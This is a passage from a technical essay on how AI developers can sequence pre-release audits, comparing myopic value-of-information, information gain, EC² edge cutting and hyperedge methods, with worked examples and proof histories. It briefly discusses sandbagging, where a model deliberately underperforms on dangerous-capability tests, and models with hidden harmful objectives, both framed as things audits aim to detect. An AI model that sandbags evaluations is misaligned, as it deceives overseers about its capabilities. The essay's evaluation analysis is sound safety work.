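| Capability audit | hold | hold | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Alignment audit | hold | hold | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Full review | hold | release | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Only the full review has a positive net value, so a developer who follows the rule pays 0.45 for it, while the best policy costs 0.12. If holding back a safe model loses $100 million, following the rule costs an extra $33 million per model. The developer would choose the full review at any price below 0.49, although it is worth running first only at a price below 0.12. Dividing each audit's value by its cost doesn't help, because the two cheaper audits still score zero.

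If the full review is unavailable, the developer does even worse. No remaining audit has a positive net value on its own, so the developer holds every model untested and loses 0.49 on average. Shperberg and Shimony (2017), in *Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem*, call this "premature stopping", where the rule rejects each test in a set even though the set as a whole is worth more than it costs.

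### Why the first audit looks worthless

After a clean capability audit, a developer who holds the release loses 0.70 on average, and the alignment audit would remove all of that loss. The clean result has raised the alignment audit's value from zero to 0.70. The value of information therefore lacks adaptive submodularity, the property that an audit's expected gain never rises as more results come in. Without this property, an audit's low score now is no evidence that it will be useless later.

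The same thing can happen with a single audit as it becomes more accurate. A test for "any hazard" might have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate both equal to e. When e is 0.5, the test is a coin flip and worth nothing. It is still worth nothing when e is 0.1, because a clean result leaves the probability of a hazard at 0.104, just above the threshold. A clean result leads to release only when e is below about 0.096, and the test is then worth 0.49 − 5.08e. Cutting the error rates from 50% to zero therefore gains 0.49, all of it from the last 10 percentage points.

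Economists call this pattern nonconcavity. It means that a small amount of information can be worth nothing even when a larger amount is worth a lot. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz analysed it in 1984, and Shperberg and Shimony describe it as the continuous counterpart of a failure of submodularity. For example, if two runs of the 10% test have independent errors and the developer releases only after two clean results, the pair is worth 0.35, although one run is worth zero. A developer who judges cheap, imperfect audits by whether each could settle the release decision alone will reject many that would be useful in combination.

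### Scoring audits by information gain

Another one-step score counts how much an audit reduces uncertainty, whether or not it changes the decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a model that is hazardous with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the developer is certain. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from one audit. As Zheng, Rish and Beygelzimer (2005) note in *Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation*, this is a special case of value-of-information analysis, with uncertainty itself as the loss.

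In the running case, the uncertainty about whether the model is safe starts at H(0.51), or almost 1 bit. A capability audit that finds A leaves no uncertainty, and a clean one leaves H(0.3) = 0.88 bits. The expected uncertainty after the audit is 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.62 bits, so the audit's expected gain is about 0.38 bits.

| Audit | Information gain | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability audit | 0.38 bits | 7.7 |
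| Alignment audit | 0.38 bits | 3.8 |
| Full review | 1.00 bits | 2.2 |

Ranking the audits by gain per unit of cost puts the capability audit first. If its result is clean, the alignment audit scores 8.8 and the full review about 2.0, so the developer runs the alignment audit next. This is the best policy. Without dividing by cost, the full review would come first because it has the highest total gain.

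The developer has to compute the entropy over the release decision. If it instead tried to reduce uncertainty about the exact hypothesis, it would still run the alignment audit after finding A, to learn whether B was also present. That would raise the expected cost to 0.15 without changing any decision.

Information gain also has no natural stopping point, because it is measured in bits rather than losses. If all audits cost ten times as much, information gain would rank them in the same order, and a developer who tested until certain would spend 1.20 on average, when holding the model untested loses only 0.49. A partial remedy is to choose audits by information gain but run none that costs more than the current EVPI. That would prevent this mistake, because the capability audit would cost 0.50 and the EVPI would be 0.49. But if audits cost five times their original amount, none would exceed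 the EVPI when chosen, and the developer would still spend 0.60 on average, more than the 0.49 lost by holding untested.

### When both scores fail

Information gain does better in the running case because each cheap audit gives some information about whether the model is safe. But an audit can be essential even if it gives no such information on its own. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example of this in which both scores fail.

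A mechanical version is easier to picture. One of 1,024 components is faulty, each with equal probability, and the engineer has to find out which. The test rig may be wired normally or in reverse, also with equal probability. That gives 2,048 hypotheses in 1,024 decision classes, since the wiring doesn't affect which component needs replacing. All tests cost the same, and there are four kinds:

- One test reveals how the rig is wired.
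- Ten fast tests each report one binary digit of the faulty component's number, but report the opposite digit if the wiring is reversed.
- 1,024 slow tests each check a single component, and the wiring doesn't affect them.
- An unlimited supply of dummy tests reveals nothing.

An engineer who checks the wiring first can then read all ten digits with the fast tests, so 11 tests are always enough. But the wiring test alone leaves every component equally likely to be faulty, and so does any single fast test, because a reported 1 could just as easily mean 0. All eleven tests therefore score zero, the same as a dummy test. A slow test has a small chance of finding the fault, so it gains about 0.011 bits and slightly improves the engineer's best guess. Both one-step rules therefore choose a slow test. If it finds nothing, the engineer faces almost the same problem with one fewer component, and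 the rules choose another slow test. The search takes about 512 tests on average.

Golovin and colleagues prove that this happens with any rule that scores a test only by the probabilities it would leave for the decision classes. Those probabilities are the same after the wiring test as after a dummy test, so changing the scoring formula cannot fix the problem. The gap widens as the number of components grows. With about a million components, 21 tests are enough, but the one-step rules need more than 500,000.

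The problem can also arise in a release decision, which has two classes rather than 1,024. Suppose a model is safe exactly when two audit results agree, and each result is equally likely to be a pass or a fail. Either result alone provides zero bits about whether the model is safe, but the two together settle the question.

Checking whether a model tried its best is a realistic counterpart to the wiring test. A low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean that the model cannot do the task, that it held back on purpose (which researchers call sandbagging), or that the testers prompted it badly. The effort check provides little evidence about whether the model is dangerous, but it determines how strongly the low score suggests that the model lacks the capability.

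Suppose the developer has ruled out hazard B, leaving a 0.3 probability of hazard A. Suppose also that half of all models, dangerous or not, fail to show their full ability, and that the dangerous models in this half pass the capability audit. A clean capability audit then lowers the probability of A to 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.18, which is still above the threshold. The effort check alone leaves it at 0.3. Neither audit can change the decision on its own, so the myopic rule values each at zero. Running both is worth 0.35, because the developer can then release the 35% of models that are safe and showed their full ability.

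The parallel is inexact because a real effort check has some direct value. Evidence that a model held back on purpose would be a reason to suspect a hidden objective. Choosing audits by information gain would also work in this small example, because the capability audit shifts the probability of A, and the effort check becomes worth running after a clean result. But a developer that judges each audit by its own result is likely to undervalue effort checks.

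### Looking further ahead

The developer can fix this by looking more than one audit ahead. With two-step lookahead, the developer scores an audit by its cost plus the expected loss after the best next step, which is either one more audit or stopping. In the running case, the capability audit scores 0.12 and the full review scores 0.45, so the developer starts with the capability audit and follows the best policy.

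Looking two audits ahead is enough only because two clean results are enough for release. If there were a third independent hazard with probability 0.3 and its own audit, and no full review, the probability of a hazard would still be 0.3 after two clean results. Every pair of audits would then score zero, and the developer would again stop too early. To avoid this, the developer has to look ahead by as many audits as the number of clean results required for release.

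How far the lookahead must extend also depends on the score. In the search for the faulty component, looking two tests ahead is enough if the score is information gain, because the wiring test and one fast test together provide a full bit. If the score is the chance of naming the right component, the wiring test and one fast test give 2 in 1,024, while two slow tests give 3 in 1,024. The fast tests don't score higher until the engineer looks four tests ahead.

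The computation grows quickly with each additional step of lookahead. With 30 pass/fail audits, two-step lookahead involves 1,740 combinations of audits and results, which is trivial to compute. Five-step lookahead involves about 274 million, and the developer has to repeat the calculation after each result.

### Valuing audits in bundles

Heckerman and colleagues proposed a repair that needs less computation. If at least one test has a positive net value, their method follows the myopic rule. If none does, it ranks the tests by net value and then values the first two as a set, the first three, and so on. If any of these sets has a positive net value, the method runs the top-ranked test, updates the probabilities and starts again. With 30 tests, this means valuing 30 sets instead of more than a billion.

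Without the full review, this method works in the running case. The capability audit ranks first at −0.05 and the alignment audit second at −0.10. As a pair they are worth 0.49 and cost 0.15, for a net value of 0.34. So the developer runs the capability audit and continues only if it is clean, which is the best policy. The true net value is slightly higher, at 0.37, because the estimate of 0.34 always subtracts the cost of both audits, while the developer skips the alignment audit whenever the capability audit finds a hazard.

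However, the method fails when the full review is also an option. The review has a positive net value of 0.04, so the method selects it without valuing the pair, which has a net value of 0.34. The developer should therefore value bundles even when a single audit appears worth running.

Irrelevant audits can also make the method less efficient. Suppose the menu, again without the full review, includes three useless audits that cost 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. All five audits have a value of zero individually, so the cheapest rank first. The set of all five still has a positive net value, so the developer runs the three useless audits before reaching the capability audit. This raises the expected cost from 0.12 to 0.18, still far below the 0.49 lost by stopping at once. *Value of Information Lattice* (Bilgic and Getoor, 2011) also values sets of tests instead of single tests, because sometimes no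 single test seems worth its cost.

Valuing a large bundle of audits is hard. Ten pass/fail audits have 1,024 possible combinations of results, and each combination implies a decision. Krause and Guestrin prove that calculating such values exactly is intractable in general, even when the results are independent given the true state. Heckerman and colleagues suggest an approximation for results that are independent in this way. Each result multiplies the odds of a hazard by some factor, and the logarithms of these factors add up. With many audits, their total roughly follows a normal distribution, which the developer can use to estimate the chance of crossing the threshold. The approximation is less useful for a handful of near-perfect audits, where one result can determine the decision.

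Bundles are especially important when audits share a setup cost. Hiring a specialist team or building a secure test environment may be too expensive for any one audit but worthwhile for six. Similarly, a biopsy requires a costly operation, but a pathologist can make dozens of observations on one tissue sample.

### When one step is enough

The myopic rule does much better when the developer would release the model without further testing, because a single bad result can then change the decision, whereas in the running case a single good one cannot. Suppose each hazard had a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.3. The probability of at least one would be 0.059, below the threshold, and releasing untested would lose 0.53 on average. The capability audit would be worth 0.27, because it would stop the 3% of releases in which hazard A would cause a loss of 9. Its net value would be 0.22, against 0.17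 for the alignment audit and 0.08 for the full review. Under the myopic rule, the developer would run the capability audit and, if it was clean, the alignment audit, which is again the best policy.

A developer that presumes a model is dangerous until tests clear it, as OpenAI has sometimes done, should be especially wary of the myopic rule. Any one clean result does less to justify release when the tests have to rule out more separate hazards.

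Shperberg and Shimony identify another favourable case, in which the developer chooses one of several items and can test them first. Value of information then has diminishing returns if the items are independent, each test measures a different item, and the value of the current favourite is known. A developer choosing among unrelated models, with its existing product as the fallback, might be in this position. But returns may not diminish when the tests reveal different features of the same item, as the capability and alignment audits do.

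In the same paper's experiments on choosing wines, greedy selection achieved about 99% of the best possible net value on average, even though many of the cases did not meet the conditions. However, the average does not reflect the risk of stopping too early. According to the paper, the greedy method gains nothing in extreme cases even though a considerable gain is available, but no such cases occurred in these experiments. In robot path planning, *Near-Optimal Edge Evaluation in Explicit Generalized Binomial Graphs* (Choudhury, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2017) reports that a myopic rule matched the paper's more elaborate method on some sets of problems and did worse on others.

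Heckerman and colleagues cite two earlier results that support the myopic rule. In a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, Anthony Gorry found that looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce accuracy. In 1990, Jayant Kalagnanam and Max Henrion showed that a myopic policy was optimal in the search for a single faulty component described earlier, when tests are error-free and the decision-maker cares only about expected loss. That search continues until the faulty component is found, so it cannot stop too early. The result does not extend to every problem that meets the two conditions, because the running case meets both and the myopic rule fails in it.

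The main condition that favours picking tests greedily by information gain is that their results are independent given the answer. *Probably Approximately Correct Greedy Maximization with Efficient Bounds on Information Gain* (2016) credits Krause and Guestrin with proving that information gain has diminishing returns under this condition. If the developer must choose a fixed number of tests in advance, greedy selection then secures at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible set. Yuxin Chen and colleagues proved a result in 2015 for tests chosen one at a time. According to *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), they showed that greedy selection performs within a multiplicative factor of the best policy under specific assumptions about the probabilities.

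"The answer" in this condition means whatever the developer is trying to learn. In the search for the faulty component, the results all depend on the wiring, so they are not independent given which component is faulty, and the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to the running case, because a hazardous model that passes the capability audit is certain to fail the alignment audit. The two audits together provide 1 bit, more than the 0.77 bits you get by adding what each provides alone. Information gain still finds the best order there, though no theorem guarantees it. Release decisions often combine several hazards into one verdict, so this kind of dependence is likely to be common.

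### Funding AI pilots

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies these values in a framework for a related decision, how companies choose which AI projects to try out. It uses the EVPI as an upper limit on what a pilot could be worth and the EVSI as an estimate of what the specific pilot proposed is worth. Its examples are synthetic, so they test the framework's logic but not whether it works in a real company.

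The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most a trial can be worth, so it can rule out a trial before anyone estimates what the trial would find. A live trial of an agent that issues refunds without approval would cost $200,000, but even perfect information about whether to expand it would be worth only $88,629, so under the framework the trial is not worth running. An $80,000 trial of a tool that only recommends refunds is worth funding, because its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is $151,051, which exceeds its cost and is close to its EVPI of $157,211. EVSI can also be far below EVPI. In another example, a test of a safety control with 59 planted attempts at misuse has an EVSI of $364,648, less than a third of its EVPI.

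A high EVSI does not justify an audit if the decision is already settled for other reasons. For example, a pilot of an agent that issues refunds after human approval has an EVSI of $335,104 and costs $140,000. But the company's risk rules forbid the proposed expansion regardless of the pilot's results, so Srivastava recommends redesigning the project before reconsidering the pilot.

Srivastava also recommends a $15,000 "shadow run", in which the agent that issues refunds without approval processes cases but its decisions have no effect. The run has an EVSI of zero for the project's financial value because it reveals errors but not savings. It is recommended because a low error rate could later justify a live pilot with human approval. The framework describes this benefit in words but does not quantify it. Doing so would require valuing the shadow run and the pilot together, since the shadow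 run, like the capability audit, has value only through the test that follows it.

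## Edge cutting: separating release cases from hold cases

A developer deciding whether to release a model only needs to know enough to choose between releasing and holding it. If the developer would hold a model with hazard A whether or not it also has hazard B, money spent telling those two cases apart is wasted. Equivalence class edge cutting (EC²) scores audits by how well they separate hypotheses where the right decision is to release from those where it is to hold. Golovin and colleagues introduced it in the 2010 paper that also showed how badly the myopic rule and information gain can fail.

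### The cost of finding out too much

Generalized binary search is an older rule that ignores decision classes. At each step it picks the test that rules out the most probability on average, and it stops when only one hypothesis remains. If all tests cost the same and can only pass or fail, it picks the test whose two results are closest to equally likely.

This rule works well for finding the exact hypothesis. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, credit earlier researchers with proving that its expected number of tests is at most a constant times ln(1/p_min) times the minimum, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis.

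But a release decision may need much less information. Suppose a model has one of 100 equally likely profiles, only one of which is safe. For each profile, there is an audit that reveals whether the model has it, and all 100 audits have the same price. The developer needs only the audit for the safe profile. Generalized binary search scores all 100 audits equally, because each has a 1% chance of a match, so it may test for the hazardous profiles first and run about 50 audits on average. With n profiles, it can run about n/2 audits when one is enough.

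The waste is smaller in the running case. Generalized binary search still checks for hazard B after finding A, which raises the expected cost from 0.12 to 0.15, as information gain about the exact hypothesis also does.

### How EC² chooses an audit

EC² represents the release decision as a set of links, or edges, between hypotheses:

1. Sort the hypotheses into decision classes. If two decisions are equally good for a hypothesis, pick either one.
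2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses that are in different classes.
3. Give each edge a weight equal to the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities.
4. For each audit, calculate the weight it would cut on average and divide by its cost. An audit cuts an edge if its result rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. Run the audit with the highest score.
5. Remove the cut edges and return to step 4. Stop when no edges remain, because every hypothesis still possible then calls for the same decision.

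Golovin and colleagues took the idea of weighted edges from Sanjoy Dasgupta, who had drawn them between arbitrary pairs of hypotheses. They left out edges between hypotheses in the same class. When audits can err, the developer sorts outcome vectors instead of hypotheses, as explained in a later section.

In the example with 100 profiles, 99 edges of equal weight join the safe profile to the others. The audit for the safe profile cuts all 99, whatever its result. Any other audit usually cuts one edge but cuts all 99 if it finds a match, for an average of about two. EC² therefore runs the audit for the safe profile first and then stops.

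With only two classes, the developer can calculate the total remaining weight without listing the edges, by multiplying the total original probability of the remaining release hypotheses by that of the remaining hold hypotheses. A similar shortcut works for more classes, so the computing time for each audit grows with the number of hypotheses rather than its square.

### The running case

Only one hypothesis, "neither hazard", calls for release, so there are three edges.

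| Edge from "neither hazard" to | Weight | Does a clean capability audit cut it? | Does a clean alignment audit cut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.49 × 0.21 = 0.1029 | yes | no |
| B only | 0.49 × 0.21 = 0.1029 | no | yes |
| Both A and B | 0.49 × 0.09 = 0.0441 | yes | yes |

The total weight is 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.2499. An audit that finds a hazard rules out "neither hazard", which is one end of every edge, so it cuts all three. A clean capability audit cuts 0.1470 and leaves the edge to "B only". The capability audit finds A with probability 0.3, so the weight it cuts on average is

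0.3 × 0.2499 + 0.7 × 0.1470 = 0.1779.

The alignment audit cuts the same amount, because the two hazards are equally likely. The full review always cuts everything.

| Audit | Weight cut at the start | Score at the start | Weight cut after a clean capability audit | Score after a clean capability audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability audit | 0.1779 | 3.56 | already run | already run |
| Alignment audit | 0.1779 | 1.78 | 0.1029 | 1.03 |
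| Full review | 0.2499 | 0.56 | 0.1029 | 0.23 |

EC² starts with the capability audit. If that audit finds A, no edges remain and the developer holds the model. Otherwise EC² runs the alignment audit, which cuts the last edge whatever its result. This is the best policy, with an expected cost of 0.12.

EC² is not always optimal, even with these three audits. If hazard B had a probability of 0.8, the best policy would start with the alignment audit and cost 0.11. EC² would start with the capability audit, which it would score at 1.31 against 1.19 for the alignment audit, and its policy would cost 0.12. It errs because it counts the edges that a clean result cuts towards an audit's score, although testing has to continue after a clean result. If it didn't count those cuts, it would rank the two smaller audits in the same order as the ratio rule for one-failure gates.

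### Seeing the value of the wiring test

Information gain also finds the best order in the running example. But it takes about 512 tests to find one faulty component among 1,024 when the test rig might be wired in reverse, while EC² takes 11.

Unlike the one-step rules, EC² uses all 2,048 combinations of component and wiring and doesn't rescale their probabilities after each result. The wiring test rules out half of the combinations. An edge remains only if both of its ends do, so the test leaves a quarter of the edge weight.

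The wiring test and the ten fast tests therefore each cut 75% of the weight, while a slow test cuts about 0.3% on average. EC² may run a fast test first, since the fast tests tie with the wiring test. But every later test it chooses halves the number of remaining combinations, so it finishes after 11 tests in any order.

### Why the scores never rise

EC² can safely look one step ahead because the edge weight it cuts is adaptive submodular, which means an audit's expected gain never rises as other results come in. The myopic value of information lacks this property. In the running case, the alignment audit would cut an expected weight of 0.1779 at the start, 0.1029 after a clean capability audit, and nothing after a capability audit that finds A. A low score is therefore a good reason to postpone an audit under EC².

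Golovin and colleagues prove that the cut weight has this property by showing that removing hypotheses never raises the total expected gain. An audit always cuts the edge between two hypotheses that predict different results for it, but if they predict the same result, it cuts the edge only when the actual result is different. Earlier audits remove hypotheses, which leaves fewer edges to cut. The property is still not obvious, because those audits also change how likely each result is, which could make some of the remaining edges easier to cut. The first proof contained an error, which Yuxin Chen and Amin Karbasi found and fixed.

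The property also saves computation. An audit's old score is an upper limit on its current one, so the developer can rescore the most promising audit first and skip any audit whose old score is below that new score. After a clean capability audit, for example, the alignment audit's new score of 1.03 is higher than the full review's old score of 0.56, so the developer doesn't need to rescore the full review. Golovin and Krause report that this shortcut made a similar greedy rule roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two problems of choosing sensors.

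### From diminishing returns to a bound

EC²'s guarantee also depends on adaptive submodularity. Let Q be the total edge weight at the start and C the expected cost of the best policy that cuts every edge. That policy cuts an average of Q/C per unit of cost. By adaptive submodularity, none of its audits is expected to cut more later than it would now, so at least one audit must already have a score of Q/C or more. EC² picks the audit with the highest score, so its first audit is expected to cut at least Q/C per unit of cost.

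Suppose the same held at every later step, with the remaining weight in place of Q. The weight would then shrink exponentially, and after EC² had spent k × C, at most about Q/e^k would remain. Write η for the smallest weight that can remain while testing is unfinished. Once the remaining weight falls below η, it must be zero. Reaching that point costs about C × ln(Q/η), and the last step can add about C more, so

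expected cost of EC² ≤ (ln(Q/η) + 1) × C.

Q is never more than 1. An edge joins two hypotheses that each have a probability of at least p_min, so η is at least p_min². Putting these values into the formula gives the bound that Golovin and colleagues published:

expected cost of EC² ≤ (2 ln(1/p_min) + 1) × C.

The weak point is the assumption that the same rate holds at every later step. C is an average over all possible results, so after an unlucky result, even the best way to finish may cost much more than C. A proof has to average over all these situations correctly.

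### The flaw in the proof

Golovin and Krause got this averaging wrong in their published proof of the general theorem behind the bound. Nan and Saligrama (2017) showed the error in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, using an example with five equally likely hypotheses and three tests.

The proof follows each hypothesis through the greedy policy's decision tree and marks the last point at which progress is still below a chosen level. It assumes that the marked points divide the hypotheses into separate groups, so summing costs over the groups counts each hypothesis once. In the counterexample, the first test can leave hypotheses 1, 2 and 3, with progress of 17/25. The next test separates hypothesis 2, which is then fully identified, from hypotheses 1 and 3, whose progress is 22/25. If the chosen level is 23/25, the marked point is the group of three for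 hypothesis 2 and the pair for hypotheses 1 and 3. These groups overlap, so the proof counts the costs of hypotheses 1 and 3 twice, and the rest of the argument fails.

Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* that the 2010 paper's bound relied on the flawed claim.

A different guarantee still holds. If audits all cost the same and the developer can pay for only a fixed number, greedy selection cuts at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the weight that the best policy would cut with the same number. With twice as many audits as the best policy, greedy selection cuts at least 86% as much. If the scores are imperfect, perhaps because the developer's probabilities are somewhat wrong, but each audit chosen has at least half the highest true score available, the 63% becomes 39%.

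### Repairing the bound

For ordinary sets, capping the measure of progress at its target can turn a fixed-budget guarantee into one about cost. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) shows that capping can destroy adaptive submodularity, so a repair needed another method.

Golovin and Krause posted a new proof in 2017, but it needed stronger conditions and squared the factor, giving (ln(Q/η) + 1)². In *Revisiting the Approximation Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, Hellerstein and Kletenik (2018) proved bounds without the square for tests with independent results. They note that these bounds don't apply to the problem EC² solves, where one test's result changes the probabilities of the other tests' results.

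Esfandiari and colleagues removed the square without assuming independence. For n audits that each cost 1, they proved

expected cost ≤ (C + 1) × ln(nQ/η) + 1.

However, this bound depends on the length of the menu, so adding useless audits weakens it. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed that dependence and allowed audits of any price:

expected cost ≤ 4 × (1 + ln(Q/η)) × C.

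The proof compares the chance that the greedy policy is still testing after spending a given amount with the same chance for the best policy after spending a fixed fraction of that amount. It does not divide the hypotheses into groups. The theorem applies to EC² because the cut weight depends only on the results seen so far, never falls, and reaches the same total for every hypothesis.

The factor of 4 may be too large, but *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) proves that it cannot shrink to 1 for adaptive submodular problems in general. In the paper's example, an engineer needs to find any one faulty component among four, each independently faulty with probability about 0.28. The first test covers components 1 and 2, the second covers 3 and 4, and the third covers 1 and 3. Each of these tests costs 1. A fourth option always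 ends the search but costs 3.6.

The best policy runs the tests on components 1 and 2 and on components 3 and 4, then uses the expensive option if both find nothing. Its expected cost is 2.50. But all three cheap tests score the same at the start, so a greedy rule may begin with the test on components 1 and 3. If that test finds nothing, the rule still needs both other tests to check components 2 and 4. Starting this way has an expected cost of 2.88, 15% more than the best policy. A computer search found a more complicated example in which greedy selection costs 30% more than the best policy.

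Progress in this example is all or nothing, so Q equals η and ln(Q/η) is zero. The original theorem and the squared version would both give a factor of 1, so greedy selection would have to be optimal. It is not optimal here, so both are false. The example is not an edge-cutting problem, though, so it leaves open whether EC² itself always meets the 2010 bound.

Jia and colleagues credit Cicalese and colleagues (2014) with another algorithm for the same task, whose factor grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. One very unlikely hypothesis therefore doesn't weaken its guarantee, though it does weaken the 2010 bound. For example, with ten independent hazards, each of probability 0.3, the hypothesis that all ten are present has a probability of about 0.000006, which alone raises the factor in the 2010 bound to 25. Golovin and colleagues state that when audits cost the same, running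 EC² with adjusted prior probabilities also gives a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

### What the guarantee is worth

Al-Thani and colleagues also state their bound in the shorter form 4(1 + ln Q). This form assumes that progress comes in whole units, so η is 1, but EC²'s weights are fractions. Putting Q = 0.2499 into it gives about −1.5, which is impossible for a ratio of costs. The developer has to divide all the weights by η before using the short form.

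In the running case, the smallest weight that can remain is 0.1029, after one clean result. The scaled Q is 0.2499 / 0.1029 = 2.43, and the factor is 4 × (1 + ln 2.43) = 7.5. A developer who knows only p_min can safely use 4 × (1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)), but this gives a larger factor of 23.3.

Neither figure is useful here. The best policy costs 0.12, so a factor of 7.5 limits the cost of EC² to 0.91. But EC² never runs an audit twice, so it can't cost more than running every audit, which costs 0.60. Even the 2010 bound, with p_min = 0.09, gives a factor of 5.8 and a limit of 0.70.

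The same is true of many short menus. If n audits cost the same and the decision requires at least one, running all of them costs at most n times the optimum. The factor that Al-Thani and colleagues proved is never below 4, so it doesn't improve on this bound for menus of four or fewer such audits. The factor can also exceed n on longer menus. With one audit for each of ten independent hazards of probability 0.3, it is 21.5, and with thirty such hazards it is about 50.

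The guarantee is more useful when a menu contains far more tests than a good policy needs. In the search for a faulty component among about a million, 21 tests are enough, and the bound limits EC² to about 2,500 tests. The one-step rules from the previous section need more than 500,000.

Greedy selection can also do much better than its guarantee. Al-Thani and colleagues tested it on identifying a toxin by asking about one symptom at a time, using data that linked about 400 toxins to 79 symptoms. The guarantee allowed about 28 times the minimum number of questions, but greedy selection stayed within 0.1% of a theoretical lower limit, and within 4% when it could ask about only 15 randomly chosen symptoms. The researchers filled in unknown symptoms at random, which may have made the questions divide the toxins more evenly than they would in reality.

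The same paper bounds the expected square of the cost, with a factor of 27 × (1 + ln(Q/η))². Squaring gives more weight to the occasional very long series of audits, which may matter more than the average to a developer with a fixed launch date.

### Certainty at any price

EC² is designed to minimize the cost of reaching the decision that all the audits together would support. It doesn't assess whether reaching that decision is worth the cost.

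The sizes of the losses affect EC² only through how the developer sorts the hypotheses into classes. In the running case, the classes, edge weights and scores would be the same whether releasing a hazardous model lost 0.9, 9 or 90. If holding back a safe model lost 0.1 instead of 1, holding without testing would lose 0.049 on average, less than the cheapest audit costs, but EC² would still spend 0.12 on audits.

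The weights also don't reflect how much damage each hazard could do. An unlikely but catastrophic hazard has light edges, so EC² tends to leave its audit until late. This does no harm if testing runs to completion, since EC² must cut those edges too. But if a launch date cuts testing short, the developer may have checked for the likely hazards but not the catastrophic one.

The developer can prevent much of the overspending by comparing, before each audit, the expected cost of finishing the sequence with the expected loss from deciding now. With error-free audits, EC² always ends in the right decision, so its only loss is the cost of the audits. In the running case, finishing costs 0.12 and holding immediately loses 0.49, so the developer should start testing. If every audit cost five times as much, finishing would cost 0.60, and the developer should hold the model without testing it. Capping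 the price of each audit at the expected value of perfect information did not prevent the overspending in that case.

The check can still miss a better plan that runs only some of the audits. Suppose each hazard has a probability of 0.03, the full review is unavailable and the alignment audit costs 0.60. The expected loss would be 0.63 for finishing the sequence and 0.53 for releasing at once, so a developer who relied on the check would release the model untested. Running just the capability audit, and releasing the model if that audit finds no problem, would have an expected loss of only 0.31.

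## Decision regions: when more than one decision is acceptable

EC² assigns each hypothesis to a single decision, but sometimes two decisions are acceptable. For example, a developer might be able to release a model only to vetted users. This could be almost as good as full release if the model is safe, and almost as good as holding the model back if it has a contained danger. Running an audit just to choose between two acceptable decisions is wasteful.

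Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, call the more general problem decision region determination. Each decision's region is the set of hypotheses for which that decision is acceptable, and regions may overlap. The developer stops testing once all remaining hypotheses lie inside a single region, and makes that region's decision. The aim is to reach this point at the lowest expected cost. If no regions overlap, this is the problem EC² solves.

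### Where overlaps come from

Regions overlap when the developer accepts decisions that are slightly worse than the best one. *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* (Chen, Javdani and colleagues, 2015) sets a tolerance ε. An outcome vector belongs to a decision's region if, given all the results in that vector, the decision's expected loss is at most ε above the lowest expected loss of any available decision.

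In the running case, releasing has an expected loss of 9p and holding has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the two differ by |10p − 1|. If ε is 0.2, both decisions are acceptable when p is between 0.08 and 0.12. In that range, the developer doesn't have to pay for audits that would only show whether p is above or below the 0.1 threshold.

This kind of overlap requires audits that can err. In the error-free running case, p is either 0 or 1 once all the results are in. Holding a safe model loses 1, so a tolerance below 1 changes nothing. A tolerance of 1 or more makes holding acceptable for every hypothesis, so the developer would hold the model without running any audits.

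The tolerance applies to every outcome vector that is still possible, however unlikely. If a one-in-a-million outcome vector would make the intended decision more than ε worse than the best decision, testing has to continue.

A third decision can also create overlaps, even with error-free audits. Suppose the developer in the running case can also choose a restricted release, which gives the model only to vetted users who can be trusted with hazard A. Vetting users doesn't help against hazard B, because a model with a hidden harmful objective may do damage no matter who uses it. The table shows which decisions are acceptable.

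| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Full release | Restricted release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hazard | 0.49 | yes | yes | no |
| A only | 0.21 | no | yes | yes |
| B only | 0.21 | no | no | yes |
| Both A and B | 0.09 | no | no | yes |

We exclude the full review and assume for now that an acceptable decision incurs no loss. The alignment audit is then enough to choose an acceptable decision. If it finds nothing, the model has either no hazard or only hazard A, and restricted release is acceptable in both cases. If it finds B, the developer holds the model. This policy's total loss is always 0.10, the lowest any policy can achieve.

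Starting with the capability audit was best when there were only two decisions, but it now costs more. If the audit finds hazard A, the developer can hold the model without another audit. If it finds nothing, the model may have no hazard or only hazard B. No decision suits both cases, so the developer still needs the alignment audit. The expected cost is 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.12.

EC² cannot use the overlap, because the developer must assign each hypothesis to one decision beforehand. If the developer assigns the model with only hazard A to "hold", EC² costs 0.12, as before. If the developer assigns it to "restricted release", EC² costs 0.15, because it must run the alignment audit even after finding A, to check whether B is also present.

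### Hyperedge cutting

Drawing edges only between hypotheses that share no acceptable decision can end auditing too early. Suppose a model has exactly one of three dangerous skills, in biology, chemistry or hacking, and each of three deployment plans guards against a different two of them. No plan is acceptable for all three skills, but any two have a plan in common, so there would be no edges to cut, and a rule based on pairs would stop before running any audit.

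Javdani and colleagues solve this with hyperedges, which can link more than two things at once. Their algorithm, hyperedge cutting (HEC), works as follows:

1. Group the hypotheses that belong to exactly the same regions. Each group is a subregion.
2. Choose a number k, the size of every hyperedge.
3. Draw a hyperedge for each combination of k subregions that does not fit inside one region. A combination may include the same subregion more than once, so that a conflict between just two subregions also counts.
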